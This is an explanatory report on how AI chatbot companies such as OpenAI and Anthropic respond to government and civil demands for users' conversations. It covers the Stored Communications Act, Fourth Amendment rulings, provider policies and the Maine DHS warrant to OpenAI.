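# How AI Companies Handle Government Demands for Chatbot Conversations

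## What chatbot companies store and who can demand it

A chatbot is a program that uses a language model to reply in text to typed or spoken messages. The models behind the best-known chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on company servers rather than on the user's phone or laptop. Each conversation therefore passes through the company that runs the chatbot (the provider), which usually keeps a copy. Police, prosecutors, regulators and intelligence agencies now ask for those copies. The provider's response depends on what it has stored, who is asking, and under what authority.

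Lawyers divide the stored data into content and non-content data. Content includes the user's prompts, any uploaded files and the model's responses. Non-content data is account information such as a name, email address, payment details, IP addresses and login times. American agencies generally need a judge's warrant to get content from a provider, but they can get basic account details with a subpoena, which prosecutors can send without asking a judge.

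### The records one message leaves

When a ChatGPT user attaches a blood test to a message and asks what the results mean, the app encrypts the message as it travels over the internet. It uses TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking. That protection ends when the message arrives, because the model computes its reply from readable text. For some of its developer traffic, OpenAI specifies that the network company Cloudflare decrypts the request inside the region the customer has chosen.

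The provider then stores the prompt, the attached file and the response, and usually encrypts the storage as well. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company encrypts its business customers' data with AES-256 and lets some of them control their own keys. Such encryption protects against someone who taps the line or steals a disk, but it does little against a demand served on the company that holds the keys.

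OpenAI also collects information beyond the conversation itself. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment history, along with the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), browser, device and time of each visit. The company estimates the user's general location from the IP address and can collect a precise location from the phone's GPS if the user allows it. If a user connects their phone's address book, OpenAI also receives details of their contacts, including people who may never have used ChatGPT.

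ChatGPT may also save a memory, a short note such as "has high cholesterol" that it uses in later chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the company stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so deleting the original chat does not delete the memory. An agency could therefore find the fact in an account after the user has deleted the conversation. ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

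The last kind of record, which users never see, is the output of automated classifiers that providers run over conversations to look for threats, fraud and other misuse. Anthropic keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, so the scores can remain after the chat is deleted. Neither scores nor memories fit neatly into the two legal classes. OpenAI's developer documentation treats classifier outputs as metadata, but a score that marks a chat as a probable threat of violence reveals a good deal about what the user wrote. It would help providers to decide how to classify such records before an agency asks for them.

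### Who controls the account

Chats on a consumer account, such as free ChatGPT or Claude Pro, remain until the user deletes them. OpenAI and Anthropic then normally clear them from their systems within 30 days. If an agency wants the account's records from someone other than the user, it has to go to the provider.

With a business account, an employer, school or hospital pays for the service, and its administrators can open members' conversations. On several plans, the customer also sets how long the data is kept, according to the commitments OpenAI (2026) publishes for businesses. OpenAI's Compliance Platform lets Enterprise and Edu customers feed workspace logs into eDiscovery tools, which lawyers use to collect electronic evidence. For Enterprise customers, even temporary chats appear on the platform. An investigator can therefore get an employee's chats from the employer without the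 provider's help. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* makes the business customer the "controller", the party that decides how and why to use personal data, and Anthropic generally asks agencies that want such a customer's data to contact the customer first.

An application programming interface (API) lets another company's software send prompts to an AI company's model. A student who uses a tutoring app built on Claude may have no account with Anthropic. The app's developer knows the student's name and email address, while Anthropic may see only the developer's account and the text that passes through it. OpenAI by default logs API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to catch abuse, and some API features store conversations until the developer deletes them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes a similar default for API text. Both companies also offer some customers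 "zero data retention", under which the provider does not keep the text, with some exceptions. For example, OpenAI still retains for manual review any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve user data from some types of account. The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscribers and ordinary API customers, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts, according to an OpenAI notice that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. It also did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their data.

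### The main kinds of legal process

Legal process is a formal demand with legal force. The kinds that American agencies use differ mainly in whether a judge reviews the demand first and how much the agency must show to justify it.

| Legal process | Who issues it | What the agency must show |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor, in the name of a grand jury or court | That the records are relevant to the investigation; normally no judge reviews this first |
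| Administrative subpoena | A government agency, under a statute that gives it the power | That the records are relevant to an inquiry within the agency's authority; no judge reviews this first |
| Court order | A judge | Depends on the statute; for communications records in a criminal case, specific facts showing that they are relevant and material |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause, in a sworn statement, and a particular description of what to search and seize |

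Probable cause is a reasonable factual basis for believing that evidence of a crime is in the place police want to search. For a chatbot, that place is an account on the provider's servers. Google has answered government demands for user data for much longer than any chatbot company, and its *Transparency Report* ranks subpoenas as the easiest to get because judges typically play no part. FindLaw, a legal reference site, describes the same ranking from the police side, with registration details and login records the easiest to get and a warrant the hardest.

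In provider policies, "court order" usually means an order that a judge grants on a lower showing than probable cause, although a warrant is also an order from a court. Google says such an order can be used to obtain details such as the sender, recipient and time of an email.

Many agencies can issue administrative subpoenas, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Homeland Security and the Securities and Exchange Commission. One type, the civil investigative demand, lets a regulator collect documents before filing a lawsuit. Another, the national security letter, lets the FBI seek non-content data in a national security investigation, typically while barring the recipient from telling anyone. A judge usually sees an administrative subpoena only if the recipient challenges it or the agency goes to court to enforce it, so the provider's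 own review may be the only outside check.

The usual framework for these demands is the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a 1986 statute that limits when certain providers may disclose stored communications and says how the government can compel disclosure. Federal investigators cited it in their application for a warrant to OpenAI, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2026). OpenAI's policy (2026) requires US agencies to provide a warrant or equivalent for content and at least a subpoena for non-content data. The company received 620 non-content requests and 146 content requests in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

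### Civil litigants and voluntary disclosures

Lawyers on either side of a private lawsuit can also use a subpoena to seek evidence, and it may look much like a prosecutor's. OpenAI (2026) handles these subpoenas under a separate procedure. It accepts civil process from two courts in California, or from elsewhere once a California court has adopted it, and it may object if the party has not first tried to get the chats directly from the opponent. A regulator's demand in a civil investigation still counts as a government demand, because the category depends on who is asking, not on the type of case. Neither of OpenAI's procedures covers a criminal defendant who wants another user's logs.

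Litigants in civil cases often get chats from the user. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, Washington Post, August 2026) describes a teenager who sued several social media companies, whose lawyers then brought his ChatGPT conversations into the public record. The provider can also be a party to the case. In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million conversations to lawyers for The New York Times, according to Tech Policy Press. No government agency had asked for them, and the users were not parties to the case.

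These disclosures are all compelled, meaning the company or the user faces a penalty for refusing, but providers also disclose data voluntarily. In an emergency disclosure, a provider gives an agency data without legal process because someone faces death or serious injury. In a referral, it chooses to report a threat to police after its monitoring finds one. OpenAI's government request policy allows it to answer an agency only if there is valid legal process or an emergency. Its broader privacy policy permits it to share data with authorities when it decides, "in our sole discretion", that a user has broken the law or the company's own terms.

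### Why investigators want chats, and how they get them

Search histories have served as evidence for years, but a search is a few words long and leaves its purpose to guesswork. A chat often includes the background, the follow-up questions and the worry behind them. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that with a chat log "there's no guessing at what your thought process is". Users also write freely because they expect nobody else to look, and they ask "very direct questions", as cybersecurity expert and attorney Ilia Kolochenko said in a story carried by the television station KEYT. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that this candor is a reason police should always need a warrant. Price probably overstates how clearly chat logs show intent, since a prompt about poisons may come from a novelist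 or from someone else using the account.

Three recent cases from the Post's report show how chats reach investigators:

- Police in Springfield, Missouri, searched the student Ryan Schaefer's phone with his consent and found that he had asked ChatGPT, on the night someone damaged 17 parked cars, "Is there any way they could know it was me".
- Federal agents investigating the financial executive Bradley Heppner for fraud took his Claude conversations from devices they had seized under a warrant, with no need to approach Anthropic.
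- OpenAI itself told the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida man who had described to ChatGPT how he would kill his former girlfriend and who later pleaded guilty.

In each of these cases, investigators first obtained the chats without a demand on the provider. Price considers Schaefer's case typical because most people agree when police ask to look through their phones. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2026) reports that agents seized Heppner's devices at his home and that he had used the free consumer version of Claude. A device search requires consent or, generally, a warrant, but it gives the provider no chance to intervene, for example by narrowing or contesting a demand.

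An unlocked phone shows police the chats still in the user's history. It does not show the provider's IP logs or safety flags, or conversations that the user has deleted but the provider has not yet erased. Police also may not know whose phone to take. Agencies have most reason to go to the provider in these situations. Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years, which is surely an undercount, since police need not present everything they collect. Providers' own statistics do not include chats taken from seized phones.

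### The decisions a provider faces

Before a demand arrives, the provider has already decided how long to keep conversations and whether it can read them, and both choices affect how it responds. The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the remaining steps happen in roughly the following order, although in an emergency they can all happen within an hour.

1. Establish who is asking. OpenAI takes all agency requests through one online portal and requires the name and contact details of the responsible official. Civil litigants and foreign agencies follow other paths.
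2. Work out who holds the data. OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its US company serves most others. If the account belongs to a business, the agency may have to ask that business first.
3. Decide whether the demand is compulsory. An emergency request leaves the choice to the provider. A preservation request asks it only to keep an account's data from deletion while the agency seeks legal process; OpenAI's US company does so for 90 days and will extend that once for another 90.
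4. Match the legal process to the data. A subpoena that asks for prompts and responses does not meet OpenAI's standard for content.
5. Check the scope, and reject, narrow or contest a demand that is too broad. OpenAI expects the agency to specify the records, the period and the account. A reverse prompt warrant starts from a known prompt or response and asks which account it belongs to, and Stanford CIS (2025) has questioned how OpenAI will apply its rule when several accounts match.
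6. Tell the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it, for instance through a nondisclosure order, or an exception such as an emergency applies.
7. Hand over only the data that the legal process specifies, and record the demand and the response for the company's transparency report, its periodic publication of how many demands it received and how it answered.

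## Working out which legal order a conversation requires

Whether police in the United States need a warrant for a chatbot conversation depends on the Stored Communications Act (SCA) and the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures and applies regardless of the statute. Courts have not settled whether the SCA covers chatbots, and in December 2026 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that it does. The constitutional argument for a warrant is stronger, particularly since the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. But the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not stop a company from voluntarily handing over what it holds.

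### How the SCA sorts providers and data

The Act covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service (ECS) lets its users send or receive communications, as an email company does. A remote computing service (RCS) stores or processes data for the public over a network. In 1986 that meant firms that kept files or ran payrolls for customers without enough computers of their own. A company can be both. If it is neither, the Act places no limits on what it discloses.

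Section 2702 limits what a provider may disclose voluntarily. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), an electronic communication service (ECS) that serves the public may not knowingly give anyone the contents of a communication in its electronic storage. A remote computing service (RCS) may not give anyone the contents of what it stores or processes for a customer. Both may give non-content records to private parties, but generally not to a government agency.

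Under the exceptions to the rule, a provider may disclose content with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient, or when it needs to do so to run the service or protect its own rights and property. It may also report child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse, make an emergency disclosure if it believes in good faith that the danger allows no delay, and give the police content that it came across inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. There is no exception for an ordinary civil subpoena.

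Section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, governs what the government can compel companies to disclose. The table gives the least demanding legal process the section allows for each kind of data.

| Data | Minimum legal process |
|---|---|
| Content in an ECS's electronic storage for 180 days or less | Search warrant |
| Content in an ECS's electronic storage for more than 180 days, or content that an RCS holds for a customer | Subpoena or section 2703(d) order if the agency notifies the user first; search warrant if it does not |
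| Basic subscriber records: name, address, session times, assigned network address, length of service, means of payment | Subpoena |
| Other non-content records | Section 2703(d) order |

A judge can grant a section 2703(d) order on specific facts that fall short of probable cause. The Stored Communications Act lets agencies delay notice to the user, which weakens the notice requirement.

OpenAI asks for "a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent" for non-content data, without distinguishing basic subscriber records from other non-content data. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) lists the records that a subpoena can reach. The list includes session times and IP addresses, but not details of the user's device or the scores that classifiers assign to a conversation, if those scores count as non-content data at all. If the SCA applies, a compliance team that released every non-content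 record in response to a subpoena would be disclosing too much.

The oldest complaint about the Act concerns the 180-day rule in the second row, which, read literally, would let an agency obtain a seven-month-old conversation with a subpoena. Stephanie Pell, a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado, who directed Google's responses to law enforcement for 13 years, add in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026) that some interpretations also excuse the warrant for content the user has already opened. For chatbots, that exception could cover almost everything, because users read the model's responses as they appear. McCutcheon, writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, considers the 180-day rule unconstitutional. Pell and Salgado would replace the whole scheme with a single warrant requirement for content. Members of Congress have introduced bills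 to update the law in every Congress for the past 15 years, they note in Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), but the exceptions remain.

### Whether a chatbot fits the Act

The Stored Communications Act's coverage of a chatbot conversation depends on whether prompts and responses are the "contents" of an electronic communication, and whether the company that runs the chatbot provides an electronic communication service (ECS) or a remote computing service (RCS).

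The argument that prompts and responses count as contents is persuasive. The Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Salgado and Pell argue that a prompt to an AI service qualifies "even if there is no second party or communicant". Riana Pfefferkorn quotes that passage with approval in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* and adds an argument from website cases. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that passes between a visitor's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer answers. They have disagreed about which parts count as contents, but search queries and the text that people enter into online forms have qualified. A prompt is hard to distinguish from either, and a response conveys the substance of the exchange just as directly.

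The website cases give much weaker support for treating the company as a covered provider. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that JetBlue was not one, although customers sent it data through its website to book flights. The airline used communication services to sell tickets but did not provide them. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* explains more generally that the Act does not govern how the government gets records that one side of an exchange keeps for itself. On that view, a ChatGPT user is writing to OpenAI much as a traveler writes to an airline. OpenAI would then be the intended recipient of every prompt and could itself consent to disclosure.

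Salgado and Pell answer that a communication under the Act needs no other party. The comparison with JetBlue also has a weakness. The airline's customers wanted a flight, and the data processing was incidental, whereas a chatbot user wants the processing itself, which is close to what an RCS sells. The RCS provisions, written in 1986, also cover material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer has sent in, which describes a model's response rather well.

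The RCS provisions have another condition that is harder to meet. They protect content only if the provider holds it solely to provide storage or processing and is not authorized to access it for any other service. OpenAI and Anthropic may use consumer chats to train their models, depending on the user's settings, and both scan chats for misuse. A court could decide that training is a separate purpose that takes those chats outside the Act. Business accounts, which both companies exclude from training by default, come closer to meeting this condition. It would be odd if paid business accounts had statutory protection that free consumer accounts lacked.

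A California appeals court reasoned similarly in July 2024, when it held that the Act did not cover Snap and Meta because they could use customers' messages for their own purposes. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, called the decision "a whopper" that upset decades of settled understanding. The California Supreme Court later took up the case, so a provider should check the decision's current status before acting on it.

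At a 2026 privacy conference, a panel on police demands for AI chats nevertheless agreed that many chatbots are probably both an ECS and an RCS, which would mean the Act covers them. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of the panel, says the speakers also accepted that the Act's outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree.

Federal practice also suggests, though not clearly, that the SCA applies. When a Homeland Security agent applied for the warrant to OpenAI, he cited section 2703 in his affidavit as the source of the court's authority. Pfefferkorn reads this as close to a concession that the SCA applies. But the agent cited the ECS, RCS and customer-records provisions together, without choosing between them, and she acknowledges that he may have copied the language from a template for email warrants.

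Her other example is an FBI warrant to xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. The FBI already knew whom it was investigating and used the warrant to obtain that person's prompts. The warrant is sealed, so nobody outside the case can tell whether it relied on the SCA. Federal agents got warrants for prompts in both cases, but an agency may do that out of caution or because it thinks the Constitution requires one. OpenAI also acts as if the SCA applies, since its policy on preservation requests follows section 2703(f).

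### Judge Corley's ruling

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal district court in Northern California addressed the question directly, but briefly, when she ruled on whether chat logs in a group of civil lawsuits should stay secret. The logs belonged to the user who carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia. Victims, families and the provincial government are among the plaintiffs suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

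Court records in the United States are normally open, so a party that wants to seal them must give specific, compelling reasons. The Canadian Press, in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), reports that OpenAI argued for sealing the logs by citing provincial privacy law, an ongoing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act (SCA). Judge Corley accepted none of these reasons and found that OpenAI had not shown that the SCA applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the logs released on December 8 with narrow redactions, but held back conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties work out how to file them under seal.

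Corley found only that OpenAI had not met its burden in this motion. She did not hold that ChatGPT lies outside the SCA, and OpenAI could win in another case with a fuller argument. No agency was demanding data from the company, so she did not have to decide what section 2703 or the Fourth Amendment requires of police. A district judge's ruling also does not bind other courts or other judges in the same district. The Canadian Press reports her conclusion on the SCA but not her reasoning, so it is unclear whether OpenAI argued the ECS and RCS definitions in any detail.

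The ruling could still matter in practice. It comes from the federal district that includes OpenAI's headquarters, and a prosecutor or civil litigant who wants chats without a warrant can now cite it. OpenAI's published procedures also assume that the Act governs its dealings with American agencies, but the company has now failed to persuade a court of this.

### What would follow if the Act did not apply

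Without section 2703, the statutory warrant requirement for compelled disclosure would disappear. A grand jury can subpoena records from almost any business, and no comparable federal statute would give conversations stronger protection. The Fourth Amendment would be the main obstacle to a subpoena for a user's chats.

Investigators would also lose powers if the SCA did not cover chatbots. A federal warrant ordinarily reaches only property in the issuing court's own district, but the SCA lets a court with jurisdiction over the offense send a warrant to a provider elsewhere. The Homeland Security affidavit depended on that power, because it was filed in Maine for records held by a California company. The Act also requires providers to preserve data on request, serves as the usual authority for nondisclosure orders, and gives providers immunity from lawsuits when they comply with legal process.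 Prosecutors may therefore hesitate to press the argument that OpenAI failed to rebut.

Voluntary disclosure would change more, because without section 2702 the Act would not stop a provider from giving conversations to police, a regulator or a private buyer. Contracts, consumer protection law and other privacy statutes would still apply, but contracts may not help much because OpenAI reserves the right in its privacy policy to share data with authorities when it decides that a user has broken the law. The Fourth Amendment does not generally govern a private company that acts on its own initiative. So even if a user had a constitutional right against a police demand for a conversation, the user could have no federal right to stop the company from volunteering it to the police.

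A ruling that chatbots fall outside the two definitions would also affect laws other than the SCA. Pervaiz (2026) points out in *The Stored Communications Act at 40* that the same definitions help set the scope of Section 702, the foreign intelligence surveillance law, and of the CLOUD Act, which deals with data held abroad.

### From bank records to location history

Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in the 1970s, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they voluntarily share with a business, such as the checks they deposit at a bank or the phone numbers they dial. Police who obtain those records have not conducted a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, so they do not need a warrant. Applied literally, the doctrine would cover every prompt typed into a commercial chatbot.

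Courts have since limited the SCA in three decisions. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had used a subpoena and a section 2703(d) order to obtain thousands of a businessman's emails from his internet provider. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a provider, and that the SCA was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government obtain them without a warrant. The decision binds courts in only four states, but large technology companies adopted its rule nationwide, so the 180-day exception now matters less in practice than the statute's text suggests.

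*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended the idea from content to records that a phone generates automatically. The Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to obtain seven or more days of a suspect's location history, which the phone company had compiled from the cell towers his phone used. The Court stressed how much such records reveal, how cheaply police can search years of them, and how little choice people have about carrying a phone. It left open whether police need a warrant for a shorter period.

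In *Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search by obtaining phone location data from Google, however short the period it covered. Police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to provide data on every device in a certain area at a certain time. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes how Google first supplied anonymized data on phones within 150 meters of the building during one hour, then the wider movements of some of them, and finally the identities of a few users. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the location history as the user's own property. Three justices dissented. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court.

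Chatbot providers may also hold precise locations from users' phones, which the ruling covers without any extension. The law firm ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) concludes that the government now needs a warrant to compel such data from any company that holds it. A provider should therefore not release GPS records in response to a section 2703(d) order, even though they are non-content data.

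### Whether *Chatrie* protects conversations

According to *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026), the Court considered how sensitive the data is and whether the user shared it because they wanted the third party to have it. The argument for extending the ruling starts with these two considerations.

The sensitivity of chats favors protecting them. Kagan worried that location records could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defense lawyer. A chat log may contain what the person planned to say during that visit. The Court also supported its conclusion by comparing location history to emails, documents, photographs and calendars that remain private on Google's servers. A chatbot conversation resembles an email or a private document more closely than a list of coordinates does, so the comparison fits chats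 better than it fit the location history in *Chatrie*. If even an hour of location history is protected, an agency would have difficulty arguing that a single conversation is too short to be protected.

The main difficulty is whether the user "shared" a chat. The Court asked whether someone had shared data "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it". Google's location history builds up in the background, and an email company carries a letter to someone else, but a chatbot user types a prompt so that the company's model will use it. A prosecutor could argue that this is sharing in the normal sense, and that the prompt is more like a question to a bank clerk than a sealed envelope.

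Defense lawyers answer that processing by a machine differs from disclosure to people. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which litigated the case, reads the Court's test as excluding processing by a technology company. This reading fits the Court's list, since Google's software also processes calendars and photographs to make them useful. It fits less well where a company trains on conversations or has staff review flagged ones. But the Court was skeptical that tapping through an app's settings is a real choice to share, and it held that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Asking ChatGPT a question is also fairly ordinary, since by Pfefferkorn's account more than a tenth of the world's population uses it every week.

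Some judges have viewed users' choices less generously. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that on January 5, 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for 20 million ChatGPT logs in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, Stein distinguished the logs from wiretapped phone calls because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. The phrase resembles the language of third-party doctrine cases, but it carries limited weight here because Stein was weighing privacy against relevance in civil discovery, with safeguards such as removing users' identities, and he wrote before *Chatrie*.

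State supreme courts have split on whether Google searches, the closest existing comparison to chatbot prompts, are private. Colorado's has held that they are, and Pennsylvania's has disagreed. NACDL argues that prompts are "not materially different" from search queries and urges lawyers to revisit adverse rulings. The comparison will hurt chatbot users if a court accepts it but follows Pennsylvania. They would do better to stress how prompts differ from searches, since a long exchange about a marriage or an illness is more like correspondence than like a search for a restaurant.

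Plug-ins and agents could also make it harder to argue that a user expected privacy, because they may spread a conversation among several companies, as the Perkins Coie panel warned before *Chatrie*. A person who asks an agent to book a clinic appointment wants the clinic to receive some of the information, but does not necessarily want anyone to read the rest of the conversation. Lower courts have yet to draw that distinction.

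Commentators disagree about how far the decision goes. Laperruque and Ringrose write that the Court consigned the third-party doctrine "to the dustbin" for services such as email, photos and health logs. Just Security's analysis calls the ruling narrow and notes that the Court has never fully explained why location records are protected but bank records still are not. The holding does seem narrow, since it concerns only location. Pfefferkorn also notes that many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly in cases about other kinds of digital surveillance. Even so, a police demand for the conversations in a named person's account now looks very hard to defend without a warrant, because *Warshak* and *Chatrie* both support requiring one, on different grounds. The Court left open whether police may use a reverse prompt warrant to find an unknown user.

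If police already have a user's chats, winning the constitutional argument may not help the user. Courts often admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on the law or a court order in force at the time, and Timothy Carpenter lost on that ground after winning in the Supreme Court. The SCA itself does not provide for excluding evidence. Insisting on a warrant is therefore most effective before disclosure, when usually only the provider can do it.

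### What the companies promise

A provider can require a warrant for content whatever the courts eventually decide about the SCA. The published policies of three chatbot companies differ on whether to require one.

| Provider | Legal process required for content | Commits to a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Valid warrant or equivalent" | Yes, for US agencies |
| Anthropic | Valid legal process, for example a subpoena or warrant | No |
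| xAI | "Appropriate legal process", such as a subpoena, court order or warrant | No |

OpenAI's rule is the clearest, although the policy does not define "equivalent". Anthropic applies one standard to all user information, whether or not it is content. Pfefferkorn quotes xAI's wording and calls it more ambiguous than OpenAI's. Anthropic or xAI could therefore release conversations in response to a subpoena without violating its published policy. That does not show that either has done so, and the FBI did use a warrant for the Grok prompts. But users and auditors cannot hold a company to a standard it has not stated, and both companies could fix this by adding one sentence to their policies.

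Google, Microsoft and Meta also run chatbots, and have handled police demands for much longer. By 2013 all three had said publicly that they required a warrant for the contents of private messages. Those commitments covered email and social media, so anyone comparing the companies should check whether the current wording also covers conversations with Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI.

Pfefferkorn argues that a company benefits from deciding in advance which legal order it will require, because staff then treat similar demands alike and agencies know what to bring. A clear rule also places little burden on the company. ZwillGen notes that providers face no liability under the Fourth Amendment, and that a provider that complies with a section 2703(d) order should generally keep its statutory immunity unless a court has already ruled on the point. A provider that asks for a warrant is therefore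 mainly protecting its users, and an agency with probable cause can get a warrant.

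## Checking a demand's scope, contesting it and telling the user

A demand can come with the right kind of legal process and still be too broad. The judge who signs a warrant hears only from the police, and the people whose records it covers usually do not know it exists. Unless the provider tells the user in time, it is often the only party that can object before the records are disclosed.

### OpenAI's checklist

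OpenAI publishes six requirements for requests from US agencies. It does not explain them, but the purpose of each is fairly clear, and a compliance team can use them as a checklist.

1. The request must be valid, enforceable legal process that compels OpenAI to produce the data. This stops staff from treating an agent's letter or phone call as an order.
2. It must name the official authorized to serve it and give contact details. The provider can then check that the official exists, which makes it harder for an impostor to obtain someone's chats.
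3. It must state "with particularity" which categories of records the agency wants. Otherwise a request for billing details could grow into a request for the whole account.
4. It must give a production date, unless the legal process already makes one clear. The date shows how long the provider has to review the demand, notify the user and, if necessary, go to court.
5. It must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". This keeps the provider from disclosing the records of someone with a similar name, and it is also the main obstacle to a search through every user's chats.
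6. It must specify a time period, so that an investigation of one week in March does not reach three years of conversations.

In *Law Enforcement Requests*, Anthropic asks for similar details about the agency and the person handling the matter. Anthropic also sends agencies to its business and API customers first, which can narrow a demand because the customer knows who its users are and what the records mean. But this protects the customer more than it protects the customer's employees or students, because an employer may hand over a worker's chats without objecting or telling the worker. An agency that suspects the customer itself will also have good reason to refuse to go to the customer first.

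The six requirements mostly test a demand's form, not its merits. A warrant for the chats of a named protester could meet all of them. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would go to court if a warrant rested on prompts about protesting, abortion or a person's immigration status. OpenAI doesn't say in its policy whether it would. A provider also has difficulty judging probable cause, because it usually receives the warrant without the sworn statement behind it. It can judge breadth much better, since it knows how many users a demand would affect.

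### The Maine warrant

The best-known test of these requirements is the warrant that Homeland Security Investigations, a unit of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), served on OpenAI in 2025. Brewster (2025) reported it in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* after a court in Maine unsealed the papers.

Agents had been trying since 2019 to identify the person behind a group of child abuse sites on the dark web. The group included at least 15 sites with at least 300,000 users, according to heise online's *Precedent*. The sites ran on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The suspected administrator mentioned to an undercover agent in a chat that he used ChatGPT, then shared some of his prompts and the responses.

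The exchanges had nothing to do with the crimes. One began with the question "What would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek?" Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* describes another about a 200,000-word poem, for which ChatGPT had written a sample in the style of Donald Trump about his love for the Village People's song "Y.M.C.A." The agents quoted this material in their affidavit to identify the account, since OpenAI could search for those words without a name or email address.

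Accounts of what the agents wanted from OpenAI differ. Pfefferkorn quotes Brewster's description of the warrant, which lists the user's other conversations, the names and addresses on the relevant accounts, and any payment data. Gizmodo reports that DHS did not ask for identifying information because it believed it already knew who the man was. Brewster's description is probably the better guide to the warrant. It is clearer that the agents did not need OpenAI's help to identify him. He had told the undercover agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that his father had served in Afghanistan and that he was undergoing medical examinations. These and other clues led them to a 36-year-old man who had worked at the US air base at Ramstein.

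OpenAI responded with an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. Prosecutors charged the man with conspiring to promote and distribute child abuse material, in *United States v. Hoehner*. No later account of the prosecution appears to show whether prosecutors relied on the spreadsheet or whether the defense challenged the warrant, and Gizmodo noted that the warrant seemed to have been sealed again, so it is hard to tell how much the search contributed to the case. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney in Texas, still expects "a lot more warrants" like this one, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

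Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly scoped for two reasons. The agents wanted one particular user, and the affidavit gave ample grounds for connecting him to the sites. The agents also limited the request to an account that had entered a specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy responses, so a false match was very unlikely. The responses matter more than the prompt because many people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Star Trek, but a model varies its wording, so two users are unlikely to receive the same long answer.

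### A warrant for everyone who asked about an address

Suppose instead that police investigating a fire at 123 Main Street use a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify everyone who mentioned that address to ChatGPT in the previous two weeks. The table applies OpenAI's checklist to both warrants.

| Requirement | Maine warrant | Address warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable process | Met: a federal search warrant | Met, if a judge signs it |
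| Named official | Probably met: a Homeland Security agent swore the affidavit | Easy to meet |
| Particular categories | Met, although the user's other conversations are a broad category | Easy to meet: names and email addresses only |
| Production date | Not reported | Easy to meet |
| Unambiguous account | Met: the quoted text should match one account | Not met: the address could match any number of accounts |
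| Time period | Not reported | Met: two weeks |

The address warrant meets almost every requirement and even looks narrower in the categories of data it seeks. The only requirement it might fail is the one on accounts. Pfefferkorn argues that a list of everyone who entered a prompt would violate that requirement. But the policy refers to "account(s)", so an agency could reply that "every account containing this address" does identify the accounts. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating that it will reject a request that matches more than one user.

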